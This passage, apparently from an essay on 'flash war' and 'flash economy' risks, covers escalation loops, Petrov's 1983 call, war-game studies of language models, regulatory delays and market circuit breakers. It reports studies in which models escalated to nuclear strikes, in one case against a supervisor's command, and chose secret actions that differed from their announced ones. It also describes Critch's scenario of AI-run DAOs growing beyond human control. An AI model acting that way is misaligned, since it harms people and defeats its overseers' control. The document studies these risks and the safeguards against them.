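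| Event | A's estimate of an attack by B | B's estimate of an attack by A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A's sensor gives a false reading | 9% | 0.1% |
| A raises its alert and B detects it | 9% | 2% |
| B raises its alert and A detects it | 67% | 2% |
| A raises its alert again | 67% | 29% |
| B raises its alert again | 98% | 29% |
| A raises its alert again | 98% | 89% |

Both systems now rate an attack as nearly certain, though neither country planned one. Only the first sensor reading was false, but each system then treated the other's reaction to its own alert as new evidence of hostile plans. A factor smaller than 20 would slow the spiral without stopping it, as long as each side kept reacting.

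If the five reactions took an hour each, a general would have five hours in which to make a phone call, but at a second each they would be over before anyone had read the first message.

### What Stanislav Petrov did with a few minutes

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the computer system was new. He reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

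Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough time to consider whether anyone would attack like this, which the system had no way of doing. Waiting also allowed time for evidence from ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later and showed nothing.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the report too. But some Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a surprise attack, so they might have believed it. The case is good evidence that a pause can expose a false alarm. However, the pause depended on an officer departing from his instructions, which the teams in Critch's story fail to do.

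### Language models in war games

Armed forces already use language models for analysis and planning, though nobody proposes to give one control of nuclear weapons. The models' advice could speed up the escalation loop or slow it down, and researchers have tested this in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the crisis lasted 14 simulated days, and the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to open conflict. Every model escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of the game. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.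 The jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern.

That experiment had no human players to compare with. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate the players' discussion or only name the team's actions. Some of the aggression in such games may therefore come from the setup.

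The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models in which better reasoning didn't reduce the risk, and models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's command.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

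Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This suggests a model that seems restrained in an unhurried test may behave quite differently in a crisis. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects. The scoring also favoured escalation, because the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory. The percentages are rough because there were only 21 games.

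*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, based on 151 expert-written scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models threatened to do so in 8% to 22% of answers.

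The length of Payne's games explains part of the gap between 2% and 95%. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two players. If each choice had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The scoring and the opponent's provocations could explain much of the rest.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in the countries' strategies, and the researchers had no human answers to compare with.

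The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the role of a country with nuclear weapons facing one without them. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Models may give different advice in a real crisis than in a game.

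These experiments show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a translation or a second attempt, which makes it a poor basis for a decision that leaves no time for checking. We can't predict from them how a government would act on that advice.

### Reasons to doubt a flash war

Missile flight times already force leaders to decide quickly. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take far less. Nuclear powers have faced this pressure for decades, and automation doesn't make the missiles fly faster. Software that assessed a warning sooner could give leaders more time to think, unless they used the time saved to act earlier.

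Better sensors would reduce false alarms. In the 50-year example, halving the error rate cuts the chance of war from 63% to 39%. But better sensors would do less to stop the escalation loop, in which every sensor reading after the first was correct. Sensors that detect smaller troop movements might also give each side more to react to.

States also have strong reasons not to delegate a nuclear launch to software. No leader wants a software fault to destroy the country. A state with missiles on hidden submarines can wait out a suspected attack and still retaliate if it proves real. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues.

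Officers may resist too. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the US Navy shelved an experimental combat drone because its pilots didn't want it. He also thought a flash war between physical machines was "probably not that plausible", because robots take time to move and people could begin to react in that time. He was more worried about cyberspace, where attacks and counterattacks could take milliseconds.

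Delegation is more likely below the nuclear level. At least 30 countries have air or missile defences that can fire automatically, because an attack could come too fast for people to handle. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link, so the drone's owner has to decide in advance what it may do alone. Competition adds to the pressure to delegate. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, recalls that Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines make worse decisions, but faster.

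The most plausible flash war would therefore begin with cyberattacks, drones or missile defences. Leaders would keep control of their nuclear weapons, but they could face a crisis that nobody chose and that they didn't understand.

### How war differs from the flash economy

A war does visible harm from the start, so nearly everyone has a reason to stop it, but they may not have time. In Critch's flash economy, governments have most of a year to act, but they hesitate because people are receiving free houses and food. An early warning of war must therefore arrive quickly and be believed, while a warning about the economy must persuade people to give up something they like.

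War also does permanent damage, such as destroying cities, whereas a court can return a company to its former owners during the first months of a flash economy. A safeguard against flash war therefore has to work before the first major strike, while an economic safeguard could fail several times and still succeed later.

On the other hand, a war has fewer participants. Two governments can end a dangerous standoff if they trust each other enough, while slowing a flash economy would take agreement among many states and firms. A flash economy could also lead to a similar standoff. Critch's ends with three DAOs fortifying their territories against each other, which would leave them in much the same position as his two countries.

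No authority can pause a war for every side the way one can halt trading for everyone in a market, and a country that paused alone would risk defeat. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build a pause into every country's autonomous weapons and AI decision aids. The pause would start when the number of combatants, the number of fronts or the variety of weapons grew too quickly, and surveillance would continue during it. The Center concedes that an aggressor could try to stay below the limit, and it doesn't explain how countries at war could check that the other side's weapons had paused.

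### Hotlines and promises of human control

For now, rivals rely mainly on talking to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It could have helped in 1983, but Scharre points out that the Soviets might not have believed the answer, since the United States would have denied a real attack too. A hotline also doesn't help if one side refuses to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

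CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed to the channel at their September 2026 summit. Such a channel could help in the escalation loop, because A could tell B that a faulty sensor had caused its first alert. B would still need a reason to believe A, such as data from the sensor or A's visible return to a lower alert.

The two countries have also made promises about human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military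 actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

A week after Bessent's announcement, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

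Bessent's wording doesn't specify what counts as a major action. Automatic missile defence and cyberattacks might not count, although a flash war could plausibly start with either. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an outside inspector can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved the software's proposal. In Critch's version with human teams, both countries would still be keeping this promise when the war began.

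## How long laws, regulators and courts take

Officials would have more time to stop a flash economy than a flash war. Whether they would have enough depends on how long they take to respond compared with the problem's doubling time. In past emergencies, officials have closed a bank within two days of the first sign of panic, but took 14 years to build a shared record of US share trading.

### Growth during a delay

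Something with a doubling time D grows during a delay T by a factor of

growth = 2^(T / D)

Suppose officials take 18 months, or about 540 days, to act. A business worth $1 million that doubles in value every 30 days would double 18 times in that period, a factor of about 260,000, and be worth about $260 billion. If it doubled every three years instead, it would go through half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, and be worth about $1.4 million. A business that is already large can't keep growing at the faster rate, because one that started at $1 billion would end up worth about twice what the world economy produces in a year.

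The response delay is the total time officials take to do five things: notice the trend, understand it, decide what to do, enforce the decision and defend it on appeal. Because these times add up, the growth factors multiply. If each part takes 60 days and the trend doubles every 30 days, it grows fourfold in each part and 1,024-fold overall. Removing any one part divides the total growth by four. An appeal adds to the delay only if a court suspends the decision while it considers the case.

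### The response to the 2010 crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was obvious at once, and within twelve days the exchanges had proposed trading halts for individual shares. The SEC (2010) approved them on 10 June, 35 days after the crash, and the exchanges could start using them the next day. Any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes would stop trading for five minutes. Regulators didn't publish their full explanation of the crash until 30 September, so they acted before they fully understood it. The risk was small, because a five-minute pause does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

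Permanent rules took much longer. A mistaken trade could trigger the first halts, so the exchanges designed a replacement that blocks trades outside a set price range. They filed it in April 2011, and it took effect in April 2013. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made it permanent on 11 April 2019, after six extensions of the trial period. Investors had some protection throughout those nine years, so the delay was less harmful than it might appear.

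The delay in building a better record of trading was more serious. According to CAT LLC (2026), the company that runs the new record, the SEC could not fully analyse the day of the crash with existing records. Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all US stock and options markets. It adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was complete on 15 July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the system's initial 2025 budget at more than $248 million, compared with a 2016 estimate of about $56 million a year.

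Disputes about the system continued after it was completed. In July 2025 a US appeals court struck down the way the SEC had divided the costs (FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). To protect privacy, the SEC has let the exchanges remove customers' names and addresses, so investigators still need other records to find out who placed an order. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system from 29 exchanges and associations (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)).

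All this concerned one closely regulated industry that already kept electronic records. Officials trying to trace contracts between DAOs and ordinary companies would start with much less regulation and far fewer records.

British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader accused of contributing to the crash, on 21 April 2015, nearly five years after it happened. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had modified ordinary trading software in 2009 to place deceptive sell orders automatically, used the program on more than 400 trading days, and made over $40 million from E-mini trading. According to the complaint, the manipulation continued until at least 6 April 2015, about two weeks before his arrest.

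Sarao had traded on a single exchange that recorded his orders, but the authorities still needed years to build a case. The CFTC filed its complaint on 17 April, and a judge froze his assets the same day. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a US judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

### A new law and an antitrust case

The EU's AI Act shows how long a new law can take. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

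On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The rules now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and to systems built into products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems will therefore become subject to the rules more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

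In antitrust cases, appeals add further delay. In May 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for using its dominance in operating systems to hold back rivals, including the web browser Netscape. In June 2000 a judge ordered the company split in two but suspended the order during the appeal. A year later, the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but cancelled the split. Another judge approved a milder remedy in November 2002, nearly four and a half years after the lawsuit began. By then Microsoft's browser had more than 90% of the market, and the remedy couldn't restore Netscape's earlier position. The Justice Department's case against Google over internet search took nearly five years to reach a remedy, from October 2020 to September 2025.

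The table applies the delay formula to these cases.

| Official action | Time taken | Growth at one doubling a year | Growth at one doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trading halts after the crash | 35 days | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Full explanation of the crash | 147 days | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| EU amendment, from proposal to law | 8 months | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Microsoft case, from filing to remedy | 4.5 years | 22 | 2.8 |
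| Arrest of Sarao after the crash | 5 years | 31 | 3.1 |
| AI Act, from proposal to stand-alone high-risk rules | 6.6 years | 98 | 4.6 |
| Permanent trading limits after the crash | 8.9 years | 490 | 7.9 |
| Audit trail completed after the crash | 14.2 years | 19,000 | 27 |

The EU and Microsoft figures leave out the time officials took to notice and understand the problem before making a proposal or filing a case, so the full delays were longer.

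If a trend doubled every 30 days, it would grow 2.2-fold before the first trading halts, 30-fold before the explanation and about 320-fold before the EU amendment. It would double more than 50 times before each of the other actions, while one hectare of factories would need only about 34 doublings to cover the Earth's land. Ordinary lawmaking and litigation can therefore keep up with a trend that doubles every few years, but not with one that doubles every month.

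### Emergency powers

Officials can move much faster when emergency powers let them act first and resolve disputes later. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss and said it needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On Friday, regulators closed the bank and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, in charge. On Sunday, US authorities guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit of $250,000, and customers could get their money on Monday.

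In 1991, Congress had created the power to make this exception. Using it required two-thirds votes of the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the approval of the Treasury Secretary, who had to consult the President first. Officials therefore needed only these approvals, not a new law.

But the weekend was only the last part of the delay. A Federal Reserve review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had noticed serious problems well before the panic but hadn't made the bank fix them.

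Courts can also act within hours. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if specific facts show immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once, so the other side gets a hearing soon.

Financial regulators have similar powers. In September 2008, four days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC banned investors from betting that the share prices of 799 financial companies would fall. The ban took effect immediately and lasted less than three weeks. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, later said that it appeared to have done more harm than good. Acting before understanding a problem saves time but makes mistakes more likely, so these powers usually expire quickly.

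### Whether a flash economy would allow emergency action

All these officials already had the legal power to act, a clear event that justified using it, and a known target. In a flash economy, officials would have only some of these.

Judges can freeze assets, regulators can suspend trading in a company's shares, and a US president can block foreign-owned property after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. But none of these powers clearly allows officials to stop thousands of lawful contracts on the grounds that the contracts together make the economy depend on software.

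Officials would find it harder to identify a clear trigger for acting than they do with a bank, which either has the money to pay its customers or doesn't. The share of companies that rely on DAOs would rise gradually, so officials would have to choose the point at which it became an emergency, and the companies affected could dispute that choice. The first unmistakable event in Critch's story is the drone visits to national leaders, which come at the start of year two, after the DAOs have built their defences.

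A DAO may also have no known owner to serve with an order. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, the service that hides where digital coins came from, because North Korean hackers had used it. Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses and use of the service fell, but its smart contracts kept running because nobody could switch them off. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the unchangeable contracts weren't property the Treasury could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

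Officials can sometimes act without reaching the software, though. While the DAOs still depend on human companies, a judge could order a mining company to stop deliveries without knowing who controls its customer. During that period, the bigger obstacle is that nothing prompts officials to act, rather than that they have no one to act against.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

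Technology tends to change faster than the law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) cites a measurement in which the length of software task that the best AI models could complete doubled about every four months in 2024. At that rate, it would grow 23-fold during an 18-month effort to pass a law. A rule written for one generation of systems may therefore not fit the next, although longer tasks don't mean proportionally greater danger.

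Lawmakers can't make up for slow legislation simply by starting earlier. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that regulating technology involves a dilemma, now called the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change while it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The AI Act's original proposal, for example, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, as such models came into wide use.

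The dilemma is much worse when growth is fast. Suppose officials have enough evidence to act once automated firms control 0.1% of an industry, and can no longer reverse the trend once those firms control 10%. The firms' share grows 100-fold in between, so the time available is

D × log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 × D

That is about 20 years if the doubling time is three years, which is longer than any delay in the table. If the doubling time is 30 days, it is about 200 days. Officials could introduce trading halts and publish an investigation in that time, but couldn't finish an ordinary antitrust case. If they needed 200 days to understand the evidence, they would no longer have the power to act by the time they knew enough to do so.

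Collingridge advised favouring technologies that remain easy to correct, since nobody can predict all their effects. For a flash economy, this would mean caring more about whether companies could still operate without DAOs than about forecasting what DAOs will do.

### Using the laws that already exist

Many lawyers would object that new technology rarely needs a new statute. The US judge Frank Easterbrook argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that general rules on property and contracts usually handle new technology better than special laws written for it. Fraud, for example, is still illegal when software carries it out. In July 2017 the SEC concluded that the tokens sold by the DAO, the leaderless investment fund, were securities under existing law. The judgment against Ooki DAO likewise relied on existing US commodities law.

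Critch's DAOs would probably break several existing laws. Exchanges that convert GasCoin into ordinary money generally have to identify their customers. Brokers of certain kinds of deals need a licence. The DAO that buys property companies would have to disclose its larger stakes. Officials could act on these violations even while the public was happy with the results.

Applying existing law avoids the years it can take to pass a statute, but officials still have to notice a violation, prove it and enforce the law. Existing law also doesn't help when the conduct is legal, as when companies choose to use a DAO's software or a DAO gives away houses. Breeden asks whether rules that apply equally to every technology are still enough for finance, since nobody designed them for autonomous agents. She also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee everything an agent does.

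### When the public is gaining

Britain's Parliament can act very quickly when people are visibly dying. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the government introduced an emergency law on 19 March 2020, and it came into force six days later. This supports the contrast between the DAOs and a pandemic in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

US mortgage lending shows how long officials can wait when people seem to be benefiting. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to ban unfair mortgage practices. Over the following decade, lenders made more and more risky loans, while home ownership and house prices rose. The Federal Reserve knew who the lenders were, but it did not use its power to restrict risky lending broadly until July 2008, after the housing crash had begun.

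The EU's 2026 amendment postponed rules against harms that most people had not yet experienced. But it also banned AI tools that create nude images of people without their consent, after a scandal over the chatbot Grok, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. Lawmakers can respond to visible victims while putting off protection against less obvious risks. Companies' difficulty in preparing for the high-risk rules also contributed to the postponement.

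Governments sometimes act against services that people enjoy. In 2024 Congress took 50 days to pass a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's US business. TikTok had about 170 million American users, but lawmakers considered it a security risk. This weakens Critch's assumption that every major state would tolerate the DAOs for a year, especially once the DAOs started building fortified plants.

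Enforcement was much slower. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump, who had promised to save the app, repeatedly postponed the ban. A new joint venture took over the US business in January 2026, a year after the original deadline.

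## Which safeguards work at machine speed

A lawsuit takes years, but an automatic rule can act within a second if someone has installed it beforehand. Stock exchanges have used such rules since 1988, and experience there has shown that a badly designed rule can make a crash worse. Most of these rules respond to falling prices, but a flash economy would need rules with a different trigger, because most people in Critch's story grow richer while they lose control.

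### Halting the whole market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. A presidential task force advised exchanges to plan trading halts rather than wait for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", and the exchanges introduced the first halts a year later. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out today's US rules. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two limits don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

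A halt interrupts the feedback loop between selling and falling prices. Suppose a first sale of 1,000 contracts starts a crash in which each contract sold leads to the sale of 0.9 more in the next round (g = 0.9). Without a halt, total selling approaches 10,000 contracts. A halt after five rounds stops it at about 4,100, with orders for another 590 waiting. If g is still 0.9 when trading resumes, traders sell the remaining 5,900 contracts, but if buyers have returned and g has fallen to 0.5, they sell only about 1,200 more. The halt therefore helps only if it gives buyers a reason to return.

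Exchanges found it hard to choose the limits, as the New York Stock Exchange recounts in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). On 27 October 1997 a fall of 4.54% stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the market had fallen far enough to close for the day. The SEC's staff concluded that the limits were much too tight, since the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Exchanges then raised the first limit to 10%, which proved too loose in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% without triggering the market-wide halt.

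The current limits had their first real test in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 pushed the index down to the 7% limit on four days. On 16 March it reached the limit one second after the market opened. Each time, exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities as planned, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But CME Group's staff halted the related futures by hand, after hearing about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during the four delays. Prices can fall much faster than that, as they did in 2010, when the E-mini fell 12.75 points in half a second.

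The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because quoted prices moved less afterwards. But the exchange was asking to make the rules permanent, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have kept working without them.

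### The rush to sell before a halt

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, since they can't sell during it. Their sales push the price towards the limit that triggers the halt. This is known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices swung more widely as they approached the limit, trading increased and further falls became more likely. The paper also reports a similar pattern in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. In the crash formula, an approaching limit would raise g.

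A working group of US exchanges looked for the effect in March 2020 and found no evidence of it at the 7% and 13% limits. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% but never reached the 7% limit. On the four days with halts, its largest falls were between 8% and 12.2%, short of the 13% limit. These findings don't rule the effect out, because selling can speed up near a limit without always carrying the market to it, and five days are too few to be conclusive.

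Circuit breakers did worse in China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and closure for the day at 7%. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the fall reached 7% only a minute after the first halt ended (as DW reported). The regulator withdrew the rule that week and said its negative effects had outweighed the positive ones, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). China's limits were close to the falls that had stopped trading in New York in 1997. In both cases a modest fall caused the first halt, and traders returned knowing that a slightly larger one would stop them from trading until the next day.

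Researchers disagree about how much the magnet effect contributed in China. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a strong magnet effect in a small group of shares near their own upper price limits. The effect grew up to sixfold as a market-wide halt became more likely.

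Chen recommends wider limits in markets that normally swing more. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a large price fall may just reflect bad news. AI agents could worsen a rush to sell, because each can calculate how close the price is to the limit and many may decide to sell within seconds.

### Halts in single shares

US exchanges also limit how far each share's price can move from its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% in either direction. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The 15-second wait may have been too long to catch Wang and Saxena's simulated crash.

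The pauses themselves caused trouble on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, and many exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares, fell much further than the shares they held. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of those pauses were in just 327 funds and similar products, an average of more than three each, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). One adviser's stop orders, meant to limit clients' losses to 15%, sold at losses of 30%. Most prices had recovered by midday.

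Safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange had delayed trading in nearly half of the shares the funds held, so traders couldn't easily tell what the funds were worth. These delays can't be the full explanation, because the price of a fund that tracked the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the funds with the largest jumps in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and that the funds that lost the most offers were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest.

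Exchanges later adopted a common procedure for reopening shares, which should reduce repeated pauses, according to Markets Media. In an economy with many automatic safeguards, a halt in one place can likewise remove the information that people elsewhere need to trade sensibly.

### Limits and kill switches at firms

A pre-trade limit rejects an order before it reaches the market if the order is too large or would give the firm too big a position. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have such controls, and Knight Capital broke it in 2012. Knight built up unwanted positions at roughly $2.5 million a second, so software that enforced its $2 million limit would have stopped the faulty orders in about a second.

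A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018. If a person has to press it, someone must first work out that something is wrong, which took Knight most of an hour. A kill switch also doesn't undo completed trades, and disconnecting a firm that was buying leaves sellers with fewer buyers, which can deepen a fall in prices.

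Limits on each program work well when one program is faulty, but they don't control what many programs do together. If 400 agents each sell $10 million of shares, within their owners' limits, they sell $4 billion in total, about as much as the mutual fund set out to sell in 2010. The fixed loss limits in Wang and Saxena's simulation prevented a crash, but only when the agents' owners had installed them. An exchange or regulator would have to limit the agents' combined sales.

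### Deliberate delay

Fast traders compete to reach an exchange first after prices change elsewhere. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used records that include failed orders, so they could identify both the winner and the losers of each race. They found about one race a minute for each share in London's FTSE 100 index, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Each race was worth very little, but together they cost investors about half a cent per $100 traded, or around $5 billion a year worldwide. Removing the races would cut the cost of trading against other people's offers by 17%.

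An exchange can reduce the advantage of speed with a speed bump, a short delay before it processes an order. For example, the US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) examines an asymmetric version, which delays only orders that might exploit an outdated price, so that the traders who posted the price can correct it first. No person can react within such a short delay, so a speed bump makes trading between machines fairer but doesn't restore human supervision.

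Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a larger change, the frequent batch auction. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. Suppose news makes a trader's offer too cheap, and nine rivals race to accept it before the trader can cancel. If all ten are equally fast and the exchange handles one message at a time, the trader loses the race 90% of the time. In a batch auction, the trader can cancel before the interval ends, and rivals who want the shares must compete on price. A speed advantage of 10 millionths of a second matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval. With tenth-of-a-second intervals, that happens one time in 10,000.

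In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and his co-authors argued that traders would post more offers under this system, making very short crashes less likely. With more offers, each sale moves the price less, which lowers g in the crash formula. But the fall in May 2010 lasted about 13 minutes, long enough for 7,800 such auctions. Batch auctions could slow a crash like that but probably wouldn't stop it.

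Opening offers at longer intervals could matter more for a flash economy. If suppliers' offers for steel were opened once a day, a supplier that spent six hours checking its offer would be at no disadvantage to one that answered instantly. This would weaken the preference for fast partners that Critch's argument depends on. But it would work only for goods that firms buy through a common marketplace, and Critch's DAOs arrange private deals by email.

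### What people could still approve

As Breeden argued in June 2026, a person probably can't approve everything an agent does. In one week of August 2026, agents and scripts made 8.7 million transfers through x402, worth a total of $367,950. If a person spent ten seconds checking each one, the checks would take about 24,000 hours. At $20 an hour, they would cost about $480,000, more than the total transferred.

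People could still review large contracts individually. Suppose the DAOs planned 1,000 industrial plants and each plant needed 20 major contracts. If an official spent a full day on each contract, 200 officials could examine all 20,000 in 100 working days. Human approval is therefore still practical for decisions that are few and hard to reverse, including most of those that would give a DAO mines or power stations.

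For financial markets, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank can explore such measures in its simulations with BIS and the Bundesbank, but it hasn't adopted them. A market-wide stop would address meltdowns caused by many agents that each stay within their own limits. It would also stop the agents that were buying, so it would need a plan for reopening.

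Breeden also asked whether developers could build public goals into agents' objectives. A trading agent might give some weight to orderly prices as well as its owner's profit. This safeguard would act as fast as the agent, because it affects each decision. But an owner whose agent sold more slowly in a crash would lose money to rivals, so every owner would want an exemption. Regulators would also need a way to check what an agent actually pursues, and Breeden warned that agents' objectives may drift.

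### Separating the agent economy from the human one

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents trade with each other, and "permeability" for how far events inside it can affect the human economy outside. In a highly permeable economy, a crash among agents could quickly harm people.

They also worry that high-frequency negotiation could be unfair. More capable agents negotiate better deals, and fast agents can negotiate far more often than people. A small advantage in each deal could therefore add up, and the profits would pay for still better agents. One of their remedies is to give every user's agent the same budget of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. They concede that a cleverer agent could still bid more effectively.

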